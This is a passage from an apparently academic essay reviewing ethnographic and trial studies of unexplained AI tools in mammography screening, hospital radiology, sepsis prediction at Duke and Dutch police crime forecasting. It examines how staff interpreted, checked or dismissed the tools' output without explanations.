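The other remark relies instead on the radiologist's memory of where the tool has put other marks. The computer has marked what looks like an artefact, a flaw in the image, and the radiologist explains the mark by saying "it's often along the edge of the film". The researchers call this kind of remembered history a biography of the system.

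Marks could also lead to a recall. Alberdi and colleagues quote a reader examining a woman with dense breasts, in which a tumour is hard to see. Without the mark, the reader would probably have let the case go, but "seeing the prompt I'll probably recall". She was using the mark as evidence of disease, which the developers had not intended. This was still sensible if she thought the tool was more likely to mark cancers than normal tissue.

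### How readers learned what the marks meant

The PROMAM study is the best source on how a system biography can go wrong, because Hartswood and Procter knew how the program worked and could compare that with what readers believed about it. They gave three radiologists 144 cases with 343 marks in total and asked them to think aloud.

The radiologists tended to assume that each mark had a medical reason. For example, when PROMAM put an ellipse on one breast in response to dense tissue, they might look at the other breast, find no matching patch and conclude that the program had detected an asymmetry. This was a reasonable guess, since radiologists themselves look for asymmetry. But breasts are naturally asymmetrical, so there was sometimes no equally dense patch on the other side, and the mark coincided with an asymmetry only by chance.

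A mistake like this matters most when the program leaves a feature unmarked. A radiologist who believes that the program checks for asymmetry may take an unmarked asymmetry as a sign that the program has found it harmless. One of the three said something close to this about asymmetries that didn't worry her, mentioning the "comfort factor" of thinking that the program had "seen it and dismissed it". A colleague who writes "B" on the form has seen the feature and dismissed it, but a blank area on PROMAM's printout could equally mean that the program had failed to detect anything there.

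The radiologists were also puzzled when PROMAM marked one stretch of a calcified artery and not another, because they saw both as the same harmless finding. But the program used a simple rule to find clusters, and arteries that are just beginning to calcify can look like a row of separate specks. One radiologist made a better kind of guess by considering the image rather than the disease, and wondered whether the marked stretch stood out more because it lay against dark fat.

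In another case, the program had drawn a small ellipse inside a large one. One radiologist thought the small one was in the wrong place, and another wondered whether it meant there was a second lump inside the first. PROMAM searched separately for lumps of four different sizes, and the two ellipses were unrelated. The radiologists could have learned this from a short general description of the program, but not from examining the film more closely.

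Hartswood and Procter included such an overview in the training for their next study, in which five radiologists read sets of films from an archive of 2,002 cases, including 102 cancers. The training also stressed that marks had no diagnostic meaning. Even so, in 11 of the 16 interviews after sessions with PROMAM, the radiologists said that marks had affected at least one of their recall decisions.

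They soon began to predict where the marks would be, and one estimated that this worked about half the time. If a mark appeared where they expected it, they could quickly dismiss it. They also learned to recognise probable false alarms by their shape and position on the printout, and two said they might then look back at the film less carefully or not at all.

This makes a system biography both useful and dangerous. Most marks are false alarms, so readers need a quick way to deal with them, and the researchers found that even false marks helped readers make sense of the program. But a mark at the edge of the film may sometimes be on a cancer. Procter and colleagues (2020) describe such improvised explanations as sometimes useful but potentially "unreliable and misleading". The biography is also private, so one radiologist may have learned that the program doesn't check for asymmetry while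 the radiologist who reads the next batch still believes that it does.

### A trial in which gains and losses cancelled out

The UK's Health Technology Assessment programme funded a trial of ImageChecker with 50 readers, 30 of them consultant radiologists. Each reader judged 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with the tool's marks and once without, at least a week apart. Earlier evaluations had found that the tool marked about 90% of cancers, but it also averaged about two marks per case.

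Readers recalled about the same share of the cancers with the marks as without them, and the same was true of the normal cases. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the readers had not simply ignored the marks. Without the marks, readers failed to recall a cancer in 741 of 2,994 decisions, or about 25%. In 314 of these, the tool had marked the right place. If the readers had acted on all those marks and done no worse elsewhere, their error rate would have fallen to about 14%.

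The marks seem to have improved some decisions about cancers and made others worse. The table shows the decisions that were right in one condition and wrong in the other.

| What the tool did | Right only with the marks | Right only without the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 147 | 113 |
| Missed the cancer | 73 | 89 |
| Total | 220 | 202 |

Many of these changes must have been due to chance, because experts often judge the same film differently on different days. But chance alone would not make the balance of improved and worsened decisions depend on whether the tool was right, and this dependence was statistically significant. Correct output seems to have helped readers and incorrect output seems to have misled them, so the net gain was only 18 decisions out of almost 3,000.

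The tool also tended to fail on the cancers that readers already found hard without it, where they most needed help. But when it left a normal case unmarked, readers' rate of unnecessary recalls was six percentage points lower than without the tool.

### What happened when marks were wrong or missing

The trial contained few cancers that the tool had missed, so some of the same researchers assembled a set of cases with many more. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports the results (CAD is computer-aided detection). Of the 60 cases, 30 were cancers, and ImageChecker had missed 20 of these. Of the 20 it missed, it had marked 11 only in the wrong places and left nine unmarked.

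Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial judged these cases with the tool's output. They recalled only 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial. The cancers might have been harder to see, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the tool. These readers recalled 68%. Six experienced readers then looked at the cancers again, this time knowing where they were, and from their answers the researchers decided that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. The table gives the results for the other 24.

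| What the tool did | Cancers | Recall rate with the tool | Recall rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 9 | 55% | 67% |
| Marked nothing | 5 | 33% | 54% |
| All cases | 24 | 61% | 73% |

The differences were statistically significant when the tool had missed the cancer, and the largest was for cancers without any marks. These results are striking for experienced professionals, but only five visible cancers had no marks. The researchers also couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results.

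The readers with the tool did worse even on cancers that it had marked correctly, though this difference was not statistically significant. They also recalled slightly fewer of the normal cases. Both results suggest that they may have been less inclined to recall anyone. They were probably not just less skilled, since 12 of the 20 were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 who worked without the tool. But a general reluctance to recall would not easily explain the much larger gap for unmarked cancers. From the table, I think the missing marks did harm, though the 21-point gap probably overstates how much.

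The system biography offers a plausible explanation. These readers knew ImageChecker from the trial, where it had missed about five cancers in each set of 60 cases. It now missed 20, and the researchers deliberately hadn't told them. Of the ten readers who later returned a questionnaire, four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting. At least some of the readers hadn't noticed that what they had learned about the tool was out of date.

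The figures don't show how the missing marks misled readers. They may have searched unmarked films less thoroughly, or they may have seen something doubtful and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. In their 2005 paper, Alberdi and colleagues reported no evidence of less thorough searching, whereas the ethnographers had observed readers using the lack of a mark as a reason not to recall a patient.

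### Did the tool fail because it gave no reasons?

Procter and colleagues write that ImageChecker showed no improvement in real-world settings and was never adopted, "partly as a consequence" of its inability to account for its behaviour. They describe its output as half of an account because it marked an area as suspicious without giving the grounds. A first reader's report contains only features that a competent colleague would consider relevant. With ImageChecker, the radiologist had to work out the relevance of every mark, which added to the work the tool was supposed to reduce.

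The ethnographers spent about a month observing ImageChecker in the trial and in everyday screening, and found that readers cared a great deal about what a mark "meant". The trial data also show that readers dismissed some correct marks, apparently because they couldn't tell them from false ones. They might have made fewer such mistakes if the tool had shown what had triggered each mark. Alberdi and colleagues suggest explanations on demand, but add that an unreliable explanation facility could cause its own problems.

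However, nobody compared ImageChecker with a version that gave reasons. The tool had other faults that could account for the disappointing result, including many false marks and a tendency to miss the same cancers as the readers. An explanation would not have made it detect those cancers.

An explanation attached to each mark would also not have helped with unmarked cancers, where the follow-up experiment found the largest loss. A saliency map can show what made the program mark an area, but without a mark the reader has nothing to ask about. To help here, the tool would have had to show what it had examined and dismissed, as a colleague does by writing "B", or at least what kinds of cancer it often missed. XAI can try to provide this information, but that is a different task from justifying a positive result.

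A later trial makes the argument harder to sustain. *The CADET trial* (Arney, 2008), an article for the charity Cancer Research UK, describes two studies that the charity funded. In the first, readers used a computer-aided detection system on more than 10,000 mammograms from 1996. The researchers worried that people reading old films would recall women too readily because they were not under the pressure of real screening, so they ran CADET II with more than 28,000 women in Nottingham, Manchester and Coventry. One reader with the computer and a conventional pair of readers both examined each woman's films, and the single reader found cancers as effectively as the pair.

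The system in CADET II highlighted areas for a doctor to check, much as ImageChecker did. If one reader with this kind of help could match two, a tool can be useful in real screening without justifying its marks. The trial doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, which compared readers with and without the tool, because CADET II compared the tool with a second person. Arney also reports only how well each arrangement found cancers, not how many healthy women it recalled.

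The ethnographers also argued more generally that clinical trials fail to capture the social and collaborative side of medical work (Hartswood, Procter and colleagues, 2003, *‘Repairing’ the Machine*). This is a fair criticism of the ImageChecker trial, in which readers worked as if alone and didn't have the medical records and earlier films they would normally use. In a screening centre, a colleague might have caught a cancer that one reader let go because the tool hadn't marked it. The criticism applies less to CADET II, which took place in the screening programme itself.

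The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Procter and colleagues make. Because the tool gave no reasons for its marks, readers had to invent explanations, some of which were wrong, and this probably contributed to some bad decisions. The evidence doesn't prove that this was also why the tool failed to improve results or why screening centres didn't adopt it.

### How a cancer team reaches a decision

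A recall leads to further tests, and if these find cancer, a multidisciplinary team discusses the treatment. Procter and colleagues observed these meetings in a breast cancer clinic to inform the design of a new version of the Nottingham Prognostic Index, a score that predicts how a patient is likely to fare.

Clinicians can calculate the standard Nottingham Prognostic Index (NPI) on paper. It is 0.2 times the tumour's diameter in centimetres, plus a grade from 1 to 3 for how abnormal the cells look and a score from 1 to 3 for spread to the lymph nodes. A patient with a two-centimetre tumour of grade 2 and no affected nodes scores 0.4 + 2 + 1 = 3.4. Lower scores mean a better outlook. The new version, NPI+, would use a statistical classifier to predict outcomes.

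The team met at the start of the day, before the patients arrived, and followed a printed list in the order of their appointments. For each patient, people spoke in a regular order:

1. The clinician responsible for the case gave a short history.
2. The radiologist described the findings from the scans, with images on a screen where relevant.
3. The pathologist summarised the results from the biopsy or operation and handed the clinician a printed report.
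4. The clinician proposed the next step or discussed it with the others.

Everyone could see the same two screens on one wall. The screens could show the patient's radiology record, mammograms and other scans, biopsy images, letters from the family doctor and survival curves based on the prognostic index. People pointed to items on the screens as they talked, and what someone said often determined what appeared next.

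The team discussed the score along with the tumour's size, type and margins and the state of the lymph nodes. Any of these could affect the choice of treatment. The score is partly calculated from the other items. The pathologist had just told the team the figures that went into it, so anyone surprised by the score could ask about the figure responsible.

Nurses added details of the patient's life, and administrative staff corrected errors in the record. If a result was unusual, the clinicians could question whoever had produced it. During the discussion, the clinician filled in a form that recorded the decision alongside the radiology and pathology findings that supported it. The nurses and administrative staff also wrote the decision on their own sheets before the team moved on to the next patient.

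Procter and colleagues interpret these meetings using Bittner's concept of gambits of compliance, in which people justify what they do by appealing to what any member knows about the organisation. Bittner argued that the organisational theory of his day overlooked how members use their idea of the organisation in everyday work.

Suppose a nurse interrupts the pathologist to say that the patient lives alone and can't travel to the hospital every day, and that the team needs to choose a treatment the patient can complete. Like the clerk who admits a patient before the form is complete, the nurse justifies an irregularity by appealing to the organisation's overall purpose. Bittner called this "corroborative reference". It depends on an organisation's "stylistic unity", his term for its members' sense that its many rules and tasks belong to one enterprise.

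Procter and colleagues go further and suggest that every account in these meetings is in some sense a gambit of compliance, since it lets the others recognise that the speaker is following the proper procedure. Applied this broadly, the term is less useful. A pathologist who reads out a tumour's size at the usual point in the meeting is complying, but this is hardly a gambit. The term explains more when someone departs from the routine and has to justify doing so. Procter and colleagues describe such moments only in general terms and quote no discussion of a particular patient, so we can't tell how often the team challenged an account or changed a decision because of one.

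Their description does show why this team can be satisfied with a decision without a single complete explanation of it. The radiologist can answer for the scans, the pathologist for the biopsy and the nurse for what she knows of the patient. The clinician combines what they say into a plan that everyone has heard and could have questioned.

Explainable AI was not used in these meetings or in any of the mammography studies. PROMAM and ImageChecker displayed prompts without reasons, and the prognostic index was a formula. We therefore don't know how such a team would treat an AI prediction that came with an explanation. The order of the meeting suggests that a radiologist or clinician would have to present the prediction and answer questions about it. This could be difficult in practice, because they might know little more about how the system had reached the prediction than the readers knew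 about PROMAM's ellipses.

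## Hospital AI that gave no reasons for its output

By 2019, some American hospitals were using neural networks in everyday diagnosis. Their doctors and nurses often got results without reasons, as the British mammogram readers had. Two field studies describe how they dealt with this. At one hospital, radiologists in two of three departments made little use of the AI and complained that they couldn't tell what its results were based on. An emergency department at Duke University's hospital adopted a neural network whose developers had not tried to explain its output.

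Wherever staff in the two studies made good use of the AI's results, somebody had found reasons in other evidence about the patient. This helps reconcile the studies, even though the first seems to show that doctors need reasons from AI and the second that they can do without them.

### Three departments and three tools

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, describe ten months of fieldwork at Urbanside, their pseudonym for a teaching hospital in a major American city. Starting in January 2019, they observed radiologists in the chest, breast and paediatric departments for more than 500 hours. The study covered 40 radiologists and over 1,000 diagnoses, made with and without AI. They also held 33 interviews, mostly short conversations during work or breaks. The radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud because they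 were training students and junior doctors.

Each of the three departments had its own AI tool. All three tools used neural networks and had done well in published tests, but none gave reasons for its results. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result, and the two differed in most of the cases the researchers observed.

| Department | What the tool reported | Workload | Usual response to a disagreement |
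|---|---|---|---|
| Chest (lung cancer) | A circle around each possible nodule on a CT scan | High, with strong pressure to work quickly | Examined the area closely, then accepted or overruled the mark |
| Breast (breast cancer) | A symbol on each suspicious place on a mammogram | Over 100 patients a day, with less than three minutes for each on average | Glanced at the area and dismissed the mark |
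| Paediatric (bone age) | An age in years and months, and "normal" or "abnormal" | Seven or eight bone ages a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses | Looked at the same X-ray again and kept the original age |

### How chest radiologists checked the marks

Chest radiologists look for nodules, small lumps in the lung that may be cancer. On a CT scan, a nodule appears as a small white circle, but so do hundreds of harmless things, including bone and blood vessels. Radiologists scroll through the scan's thin cross-sections to see where a circle leads. A circle that continues from one slice to the next is probably a blood vessel, while one that stops abruptly is more likely to be a nodule.

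The radiologists worried a great deal about overlooking a nodule, perhaps one hidden behind a rib. They were more confident judging whether a nodule they had found was likely to be cancer, because they could measure it and compare it with earlier scans. The tool therefore helped with a part of the job they found especially hard.

When the tool circled an area the radiologists hadn't noted, they zoomed in on it, scrolled back and forth, changed the contrast and looked at the patient's earlier scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call these steps "AI interrogation practices", meaning ways for experts to relate the tool's claims to their own. The name is slightly misleading, since the radiologists were examining the scan and couldn't question the tool.

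One of them, Dr T, was puzzled by three marks on areas he hadn't considered nodules. After examining each area, he rejected one mark and added the other two to his diagnosis as nodules. Dr F rejected two marks because they lay on parts of the bones that protruded into the chest and could look like nodules. A colleague could have confirmed this on the same scan. Neither of them would have known what in the image made the network respond, but they didn't need to know that to decide whether the patient had a nodule.

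The radiologists thought this checking was worth the extra time. When the tool failed to load for a scan one afternoon, Dr V messaged the technician, then telephoned, and put the case aside while she waited. She reluctantly wrote her report without the tool only after learning that there was a technical fault. She explained that the tool occasionally picked up something real that she had missed. Her system biography of the tool gave her a reason to keep checking its marks.

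The radiologists were less careful when the tool agreed with them. If neither they nor the tool had found a nodule, they moved on quickly, and one said, "I now feel very comfortable saying there's no lung nodules." Such agreement is some evidence that the lungs are clear, but the tool may miss the same nodules as the radiologist. Missing marks seem to have misled readers in the British mammography experiment. Interrogation practices do not protect against such mistakes, because they start when the radiologist and the tool disagree.

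### Why breast radiologists dismissed the marks

To check a mark, the breast radiologists could zoom in on flat and three-dimensional images of each breast, compare them with images from earlier years, and read the patient's records. They seldom did so in response to the tool. One said that it "just points an area out and leaves you to figure it out".

The radiologists had little time to figure out the tool's marks. They had also learned from years of use that it marked scars and harmless specks of calcium, so their system biography, or history with the tool, gave them a reason to move on. One radiologist considered the tool "just another step for me to do". Another conceded that it was better than she was at detecting small calcifications, but said that most of those it marked were unimportant.

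The tool also did little to help the breast radiologists with the decision they found hardest, whether an abnormality was cancer. They agonized over this more than over whether they had found every abnormality, and colleagues often disagreed about the same image. The tool's symbols showed whether an abnormality was a mass, a calcification or both, which radiologists could generally see for themselves. If a radiologist had already examined a patch and judged it harmless, a symbol on it gave her no new evidence.

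Lebovitz and colleagues call this pattern "unengaged", as opposed to the engaged use of the tool in the chest department. The two groups do seem to have differed in how often they changed their minds, but individual cases are harder to classify. A breast radiologist, Dr Z, dismissed a mark because earlier images showed that the mass had been there for a couple of years. This is a good reason, and it resembles Dr F's reason for rejecting the marks on bone, which he also did quickly. Yet the researchers count Dr F's response as interrogation and present Dr Z's as dismissal without a deeper look, though a radiologist who has just examined an area may not need to examine it again.

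When the tool left something unmarked, that was even less useful to the radiologists than its marks. Dr I said that if a radiologist found something concerning that the tool hadn't marked, "you couldn't use that information" as grounds for not taking a biopsy. This is a matter of organisational accountability, because a colleague would accept "it hasn't changed in two years" as a reason to leave a patch alone, but hardly "the computer didn't mark it".

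The tool may sometimes have been right to leave an area unmarked. In one case, a radiologist had called a patient back because of an area the tool had not marked, and Dr L judged the area benign when she examined the new images. The researchers had no long-term results for such patients, so they could not tell whether ignoring the tool led to better or worse care.

### A bone age that nobody could justify

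Doctors compare a child's bone age with the child's actual age when considering growth hormone treatment, which can mean daily injections. To estimate bone age, a radiologist compares an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. The paediatric radiologists found this comparison straightforward. They had welcomed the tool because matching patterns seemed an ideal job for a computer.

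They were then baffled by its results. The tool's age estimate roughly matched theirs in about a third of cases. In one of the others, Dr D estimated that a boy was between eight and nine, while the tool's result was close to ten. She went back to the X-ray and the textbook to find out why, found nothing new, and concluded that the tool was overestimating.

She was also troubled by results such as "11 years 8 months". If someone asked how she knew that, she said, she would have to reply, "I don't really know." This is the study's clearest example of a missing reason causing difficulty. With her own method, she could point to the standard image that matched the X-ray. If she adopted the tool's age estimate, she would have nothing to show a colleague who questioned it. She also had no second source of evidence, such as CT slices, from which to work out a justification.

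An explanation might have helped Dr D, who discussed with a colleague whether the tool was relying on the wrist bones. If it was, they might disagree with it, because Dr D gave more weight to the bones near the fingertips. Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published papers that the algorithm could produce saliency maps, but Urbanside hadn't installed this feature. A map that highlighted the wrist would have given Dr D grounds for discounting the result, but it would not have shown how the network got from those bones to an age of 11 years and 8 months. It also would not have settled which bones deserve the most weight, since Dr D mentioned that hormone specialists prefer different ones.

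Part of the difficulty may have come from the form of the output. In published studies, the tool matched radiologists' judgement of "normal" or "abnormal" in more than 95% of test cases. A child whose bone age is out by a year can still be in the normal range, so the tool could classify children well and still disagree with radiologists about the age most of the time. Rounding the age to the nearest textbook standard would have removed the puzzling months without explaining anything about the network.

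### Would reasons have changed what the radiologists did?

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three conditions affect whether professionals interrogate AI results: whether the tool can reduce their uncertainty, how pressed they are for time, and how much other evidence they have. The breast department was short of time. The paediatric radiologists had only one X-ray and had felt fairly sure of their answers before they had the tool.

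This is plausible, but a comparison of three departments using three different tools cannot show which condition mattered most. The chest radiologists were also under pressure to work quickly, and the researchers do not report how long those radiologists spent on each scan. The tools may also have differed in how often a mark was worth checking, and that alone would explain why one group kept trying and another gave up.

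The study is also better evidence that radiologists neglected the AI than that they relied on it too much. The researchers write that radiologists in the breast and paediatric departments mostly ignored the AI's results or accepted them blindly, but in the cases they describe from these departments, radiologists ignored or rejected the result.

The chest radiologists used a tool that gave no reasons, so the lack of reasons did not by itself prevent use. Lebovitz and colleagues want developers to build more explainable tools, but they expect explanations to make engagement possible without guaranteeing it. A radiologist still has to take the time to read an explanation and compare it with the patient's images. Radiologists ask a colleague for an opinion only when they are in serious doubt, whereas the tools gave an opinion on every patient, including the easy cases. A breast radiologist with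 three minutes per patient might well have ignored explanations along with the tool's marks.

### A risk score that arrived by telephone

Sepsis Watch, the AI system at Duke, estimated patients' risk of sepsis, an abnormal inflammatory response to infection that can cause organ failure and death. About one in five patients admitted to the hospital developed it, and about one in ten of those died during their stay. Early treatment is important, but sepsis is hard to identify. It has several competing definitions, and experts who review the same cases often disagree about which patients have it.

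Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, describe how the hospital developed and introduced the system over two and a half years. They were members of the team that built and evaluated it. An anthropologist with independent funding also carried out 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. The system worked as follows:

1. Every hour, a neural network used the patient's electronic record to estimate the risk that the patient would meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours.
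2. An iPad app displayed patients with a score above 60% in red, and patients who already met the criteria in black.
3. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team checked the app, telephoned the emergency doctor responsible for each of these patients, and passed on the risk category.
4. The doctor decided whether the patient needed treatment for sepsis. If so, the nurse used the app to track the treatment until it was complete. If not, the nurse moved the patient to a separate list.

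The nurse was not allowed to diagnose sepsis or start treatment, and the doctor did not see the app. At the 60% threshold, only about 20% of the patients the model identified as high-risk were true sepsis cases. A doctor who got a call about a patient marked red therefore had good reason to ask what was special about that patient, and the model's output did not explain this.

The developers had decided early on not to look for reasons behind the AI's sepsis scores. Regulations promote the same treatment for sepsis whatever its cause, so knowing the reason for a score would not have changed what the doctor did next. With no agreed definition of sepsis, it was also unclear what a good explanation would look like. Sendak and colleagues add that medicine often works without full explanations. They describe the human body itself as "a black box", the phrase that became their title, and say that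 doctors rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work.

The comparison with laboratory tests is only partly convincing. A doctor may not know how a machine measures a substance in the blood, but she knows what a high level can mean and can combine this with her other findings. A sepsis risk score already combines many such findings, including some she may have considered herself. If she disagrees with the score, she can't tell whether the model uses something she has overlooked or weights the same evidence differently.

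### What Duke relied on instead of explanations

In 2016, a group of the hospital's own doctors proposed a pilot to improve the detection and treatment of sepsis. Clinicians told the team that most failures came from poor follow-up, not from failing to notice the condition. The treatment guidelines require dozens of steps within six hours, and hospitals must report to the federal government how well they comply. Most of the app's functions therefore monitored patients and tracked their treatment. Staff could find these functions useful even if they doubted the risk score, which makes it harder to say how much their acceptance of the system reflected trust in the model.

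The hospital had also learned from a failed alert system, which had displayed a pop-up message more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients. Staff cancelled 86% of that system's notifications, so the designers of the new one put a nurse between the model and the doctors.

To show that the model worked locally, the team trained it on Duke's records and compared it with other methods of predicting sepsis. On past cases from the hospital, it consistently detected more sepsis early than the other methods. Clinicians reviewed patients' charts to help choose the threshold for a high-risk warning. For three months before launch, four clinical experts who had helped design the system tried it out while it ran without affecting care. The team also presented the model's successes and failures at staff meetings.

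The developers summarized what clinicians needed to know in a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based partly on drug labels. They described the model's purpose and test results, and warned against using it in intensive care without further evaluation. They also stated that the model gave no rationale for high scores and that clinicians had to interpret them alongside other information. Doctors could learn from this formal account what kind of patient the model was unsuitable for, but not why it had marked a particular patient red.

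Staff could get the system changed once it was running. Feedback from the first group of nurses led to several changes in procedure after a month, and a new version of the app followed a month later. A committee of doctors, nurses and technical staff met monthly to deal with problems. The team registered a clinical trial in advance, set up an outside board to monitor safety, and discussed switching the system off if care didn't improve. The developers remained responsible for the model after the launch and kept a large monitor in their office showing its current output.

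Sendak and colleagues describe these measures as ways of creating accountability in the everyday sense, meaning that designers can be held responsible for how the system performs. The measures gave staff people to complain to and reason to think somebody would act on their complaints. The nurses, not the measures, made particular warnings accountable in Garfinkel's sense, so that the doctor on the telephone could see what a warning was about.

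### The nurses' extra work

The designers had planned for nurses to phone the doctor with the patient's risk category. In practice, nurses began opening the patient's chart before they called, because they expected the doctor to ask questions and wanted to be able to present the full clinical picture. One interviewee called this "due diligence". The designers had not planned this step, but it made the calls work.

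The AI gave a category without reasons, and the nurse explained it to the doctor in a way that fit the situation. She could choose which details about the patient to mention to that particular doctor, who could interrupt to ask about a blood pressure reading or an earlier diagnosis.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist and one of Sendak's co-authors, studied the nurses' calls to doctors with Elizabeth Anne Watkins for the research institute Data & Society. Royer (2020), summarizing their report in *Repairing Innovation*, explains that the system reversed the usual hierarchy, because nurses were now telling doctors which patients might have sepsis. The nurses hadn't seen these patients and were responding only to the app. Some emergency doctors did not consider sepsis a priority for their department and complained that the system interfered with their professional discretion. The nurses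 had to find ways to get doctors to follow up on the warnings without annoying them too much. *Disruption and Repair*, a Data & Society discussion of the project with a nurse practitioner and a manager who took part, mentions the nurses' knowledge of the team's schedules as one resource.

Elish and Watkins call all this "repair work", meaning the mending of working relationships and routines that a new system upsets. Conversation analysts use the term more narrowly. According to Elish and Watkins's Data & Society report, *Repairing Innovation*, the nurses did most of this work, including the emotional labour of dealing with doctors, and such work is often hidden and undervalued. They object to a view of innovation that credits building a model but not getting it to work on a ward.

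The doctors' complaints also qualify the developers' claim to have respected professional discretion. Doctors still made the final decision about treatment, but they couldn't decide whether to be called, because the nurse had instructions to call them about every patient marked red or black.

The nurses, who were used to assessing patients in person, also became skilled with practice at judging from an electronic record whether someone might have sepsis. The hospital recognised some of the effort involved by creating a full-time post to support the staff who used the system. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an account of the same project, also reports significant investment in training frontline staff and defining their roles. Buying the model alone would not give a hospital these skills, support roles or training.

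It is unclear how much the system improved care, or which part of it was responsible. Hospital managers told Elish and Watkins that treatment had improved dramatically, but Royer notes that results from the pilot had not yet come out. Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' repeated calls had kept sepsis in the doctors' minds. If so, some of the benefit came from the calls and not from the model's ability to pick the right patients.

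### Reasons about the patient and reasons about the model

The Duke study is good evidence that a hospital can bring an unexplained model into routine use, but weaker evidence that staff trusted the model for good reasons. The developers were evaluating their own work, and a company had licensed the model in July 2019. They also introduced all their measures together, so we can't tell which ones mattered. Lebovitz and her colleagues had no comparable stake in the tools at Urbanside, but they also observed only one hospital.

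Reasons were also less necessary at Duke because the task was different. The nurse called and asked the doctor to consider a patient whose condition might be changing, and the doctor could examine the patient or order a test without first deciding whether to believe the warning. A radiologist using the bone age tool was asked to reconsider an opinion she had just formed, and she could look only at the X-ray she had based it on.

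Duke also had a nurse do the checking. The nurse read the chart and told the doctor the result in a conversation, whereas each breast radiologist had to check the tool's marks herself in the few minutes she had for the whole case. Duke's developers worked in the same organisation as the users, so they could change the system when nurses complained. The chest and breast tools at Urbanside, however, were add-ons from large vendors. Under American rules, an approved tool could not keep learning from new cases, and vendors needed further approval for updated versions.

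In both hospitals, staff made the output usable by giving reasons about the patient. Dr F pointed to bone, and the nurse at Duke cited whatever she had found in the chart. Sendak and colleagues come close to saying this when they conclude that clinical decisions need explanations but model outputs don't, and that connecting outputs to decisions takes a lot of work. The reasons Dr F and the nurse gave don't explain the model in the XAI sense, since the nurse might mention a fever that had barely affected the score.

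The lack of reasons can be a strength, because doctors have to base treatment on the patient's condition rather than the score. But a nurse who opens a chart to find out why the model marked a patient red may find something suspicious whether or not the warning is correct, much as Garfinkel's students found sense in random advice. Most red warnings at Duke were false alarms, so it matters whether the nurses' interpretations helped doctors recognise the false alarms or made them more convincing. Sendak and colleagues observed that staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted later, but they do not report how the nurses' calls affected the doctors' accuracy.

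An explanation of the model might not have helped with this. A list of influential inputs could have directed the nurse to the relevant part of the chart, or it could have given her a ready argument for acting on a false alarm. A hospital could test this by giving the list to some nurses and not others, then counting how many patients with and without sepsis the doctors decided to treat in each group.

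Reasons about individual patients are also of limited use to the people who maintain the model. Suppose scores rose whenever a doctor ordered a certain blood test, because doctors tend to order it when they already suspect sepsis. A nurse reading one chart would probably find a sick patient and a plausible reason to call. The monthly committee might notice that many warnings came too late, but the developers would have to examine what the model was responding to in order to find the cause.

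## Police staff who explained crime forecasts to officers

The nurses at Duke made an unexplained score usable by looking up the patient behind it, though nobody had planned this. The Dutch police created a similar job on purpose. Their computer system forecast where and when crimes were likely, and they asked back-office staff called intelligence officers to make the forecasts meaningful to local police managers.

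*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) describes how police staff explained crime forecasts to officers over 31 months. By the end, the staff had largely stopped using the forecasts and were giving managers their own judgements instead, without the managers noticing.

Lauren Waardenburg did the fieldwork between October 2016 and April 2019. She studied the intelligence department of a police station in a large Dutch city. The department had about 15 full-time employees. She observed their work for 565 hours, attended 47 management meetings and 123 briefings, and interviewed 33 people, including data scientists, managers and patrol officers. She also did some of the work herself and eventually taught new staff to use the system. Her dissertation, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), includes a more detailed version of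 the paper.

### Coloured squares on a map

Data scientists at the national police built the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), partly to avoid sharing sensitive data with an outside company. It forecast crimes that people often report, such as burglary and car theft.

The data scientists divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and compiled three years of history for each square, at two-week intervals. Every entry had 47 variables for predicting crime. Of these, 19 described the population and housing, such as the number of one-parent households and the average house price. The other 28 described past crime, such as the time since the last burglary. The data scientists left out data about individuals to prevent profiling.

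Each week, the system calculated the probability of each type of crime and coloured the map squares where it exceeded a threshold, with darker colours for higher probabilities. Users could select a type of crime and a four-hour period, but the map did not show the reasons for the colours.

Police managers found the system foreign and never really looked at the map. "You lost me at http," one of them told an intelligence officer. Before CAS, the intelligence officers had mainly searched databases for colleagues without direct access, a low-status job that required no knowledge of technology or police work. After a test in five cities, evaluators from the police academy proposed that the intelligence officers should update the forecasts, add local information and explain why a crime was likely. The data scientists agreed but saw no need for the intelligence officers to understand the model;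 one said that "they just get the maps".

### From passing on forecasts to replacing them

At first, the intelligence officers were what Waardenburg and her colleagues call messengers. Every week they made 168 selections from a menu and typed the results into a document. One line read "burglary, Monday, between 12:00 and 16:00", followed by a neighbourhood's name. A full list averaged 28 time periods and 56 places. The staff included everything because they didn't know what the managers needed and were afraid of omitting a forecast that might come true.

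The managers found the list too long and too vague. A patrol officer could learn from the Monday line where to go, but not whom or what to look for. The lead developer wanted the staff to "enrich" such forecasts, for example by reasoning that the area might have a drug problem and that the houses might have bad locks, since addicts were seldom well-prepared criminals. These were all guesses about the neighbourhood, and none came from the model.

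In the next stage, the staff acted as interpreters. They printed out forecasts and discussed them with police officers, asking about locks, street lighting and the people who lived in the area. Managers told the staff to "give us as little as possible", and one said that the forecasts would make more sense if the staff "dared to add suspects". The staff cut the list to five time periods and two places. They added notes such as "mainly student houses" and sometimes named people who had been criminally active in the area. The managers liked the result of this recipient design, the practice of fitting what is said to its audience.

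The staff also tried to find out why the system coloured a particular square. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show this, and one staff member said that even the three most important variables would help. The data scientists sent the complete list of variables, but it didn't show which ones had mattered for any given forecast.

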